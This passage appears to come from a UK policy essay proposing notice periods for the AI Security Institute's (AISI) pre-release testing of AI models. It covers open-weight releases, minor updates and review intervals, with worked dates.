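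The length of the period also needs regular review. The cyber bill allows up to five years between reports on how the legislation is working, and peers have proposed shortening this to three years or two. A developer that releases a model every eight weeks would release about 32 in five years and 13 in two. Even two years looks like a long gap between reviews of a testing period, and an annual review based on AISI's record of how long its tests took would be better.

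### Open-weight releases

If the developer in the example planned to publish the weights on 19 July, the case for a longer notice period and a different default would be much stronger, because nobody could undo a mistake. AISI would also have to find out how easily someone could remove the safeguards by further training, which means doing that training and then repeating the dangerous-capability tests on the result.

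Publishing weights is therefore the best candidate for the approval rule. The developer could offer the model on its own servers from 19 July, after the ordinary 20 working days, and publish the weights from 23 August, after 45. During those five weeks, AISI could finish its slower tests while the developer watched how real users tried to misuse the model. If AISI had not decided by 23 August, a minister would have until 7 September, allowing for the August bank holiday in England.

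The developer should not be allowed to release the weights on 23 August just because it has had no decision, even if the cause is a backlog at AISI. But it should not have to wait indefinitely. If the minister also failed to decide, the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision, and the government would then have to defend its delay.

The approval rule's weakness is that a developer with no British business can still publish the weights abroad on 19 July. The rule would bind the developers with the most to lose in Britain but miss some of those that worry MPs most. It might also favour foreign open-weight models over those from companies that comply. When a developer is outside Britain's legal reach, early warning is more useful than a legally required wait, because defenders could use the four weeks from 21 June to prepare.

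AISI might get that warning from a cooperative developer, another government or the developer's own publicity. It should also obtain the weights as soon as they are public, since no developer can then refuse it access.

### Minor updates

The same 20 working days would be too long for a minor update. In the earlier example, a full check of a familiar model took 10 working days, so an update ready on 21 June could be released on 5 July. Even 10 working days is too long to apply to every change, because a developer that updates its model every fortnight would always have one version waiting for AISI.

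Most updates should need no wait at all, because a plan agreed with AISI would already cover them. AISI would check a sample later.

The five-working-day wait for designated digital firms was too short for testing the major model, but it suits doubtful cases, where AISI only has to decide whether a test is necessary. Suppose a developer gives its model a new tool for running code and believes the change is minor. On 21 June it notifies AISI and provides its test results and access to the updated version. AISI runs its automated questions, which take about three days, and decides by 28 June. If AISI says nothing, the developer can release the update. If AISI finds that the tool makes the model much better at hacking, it treats the update as a major release. The 20 working days then count from 21 June, so the developer waits until 19 July at the latest unless AISI has grounds for an extension.

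Counting from the original filing matters because a developer that honestly reported a doubtful change would otherwise wait a week longer than one that called it major from the start. The developer should also be able to split the update, releasing the bug fixes and better translations on 21 June and holding back only the new tool.
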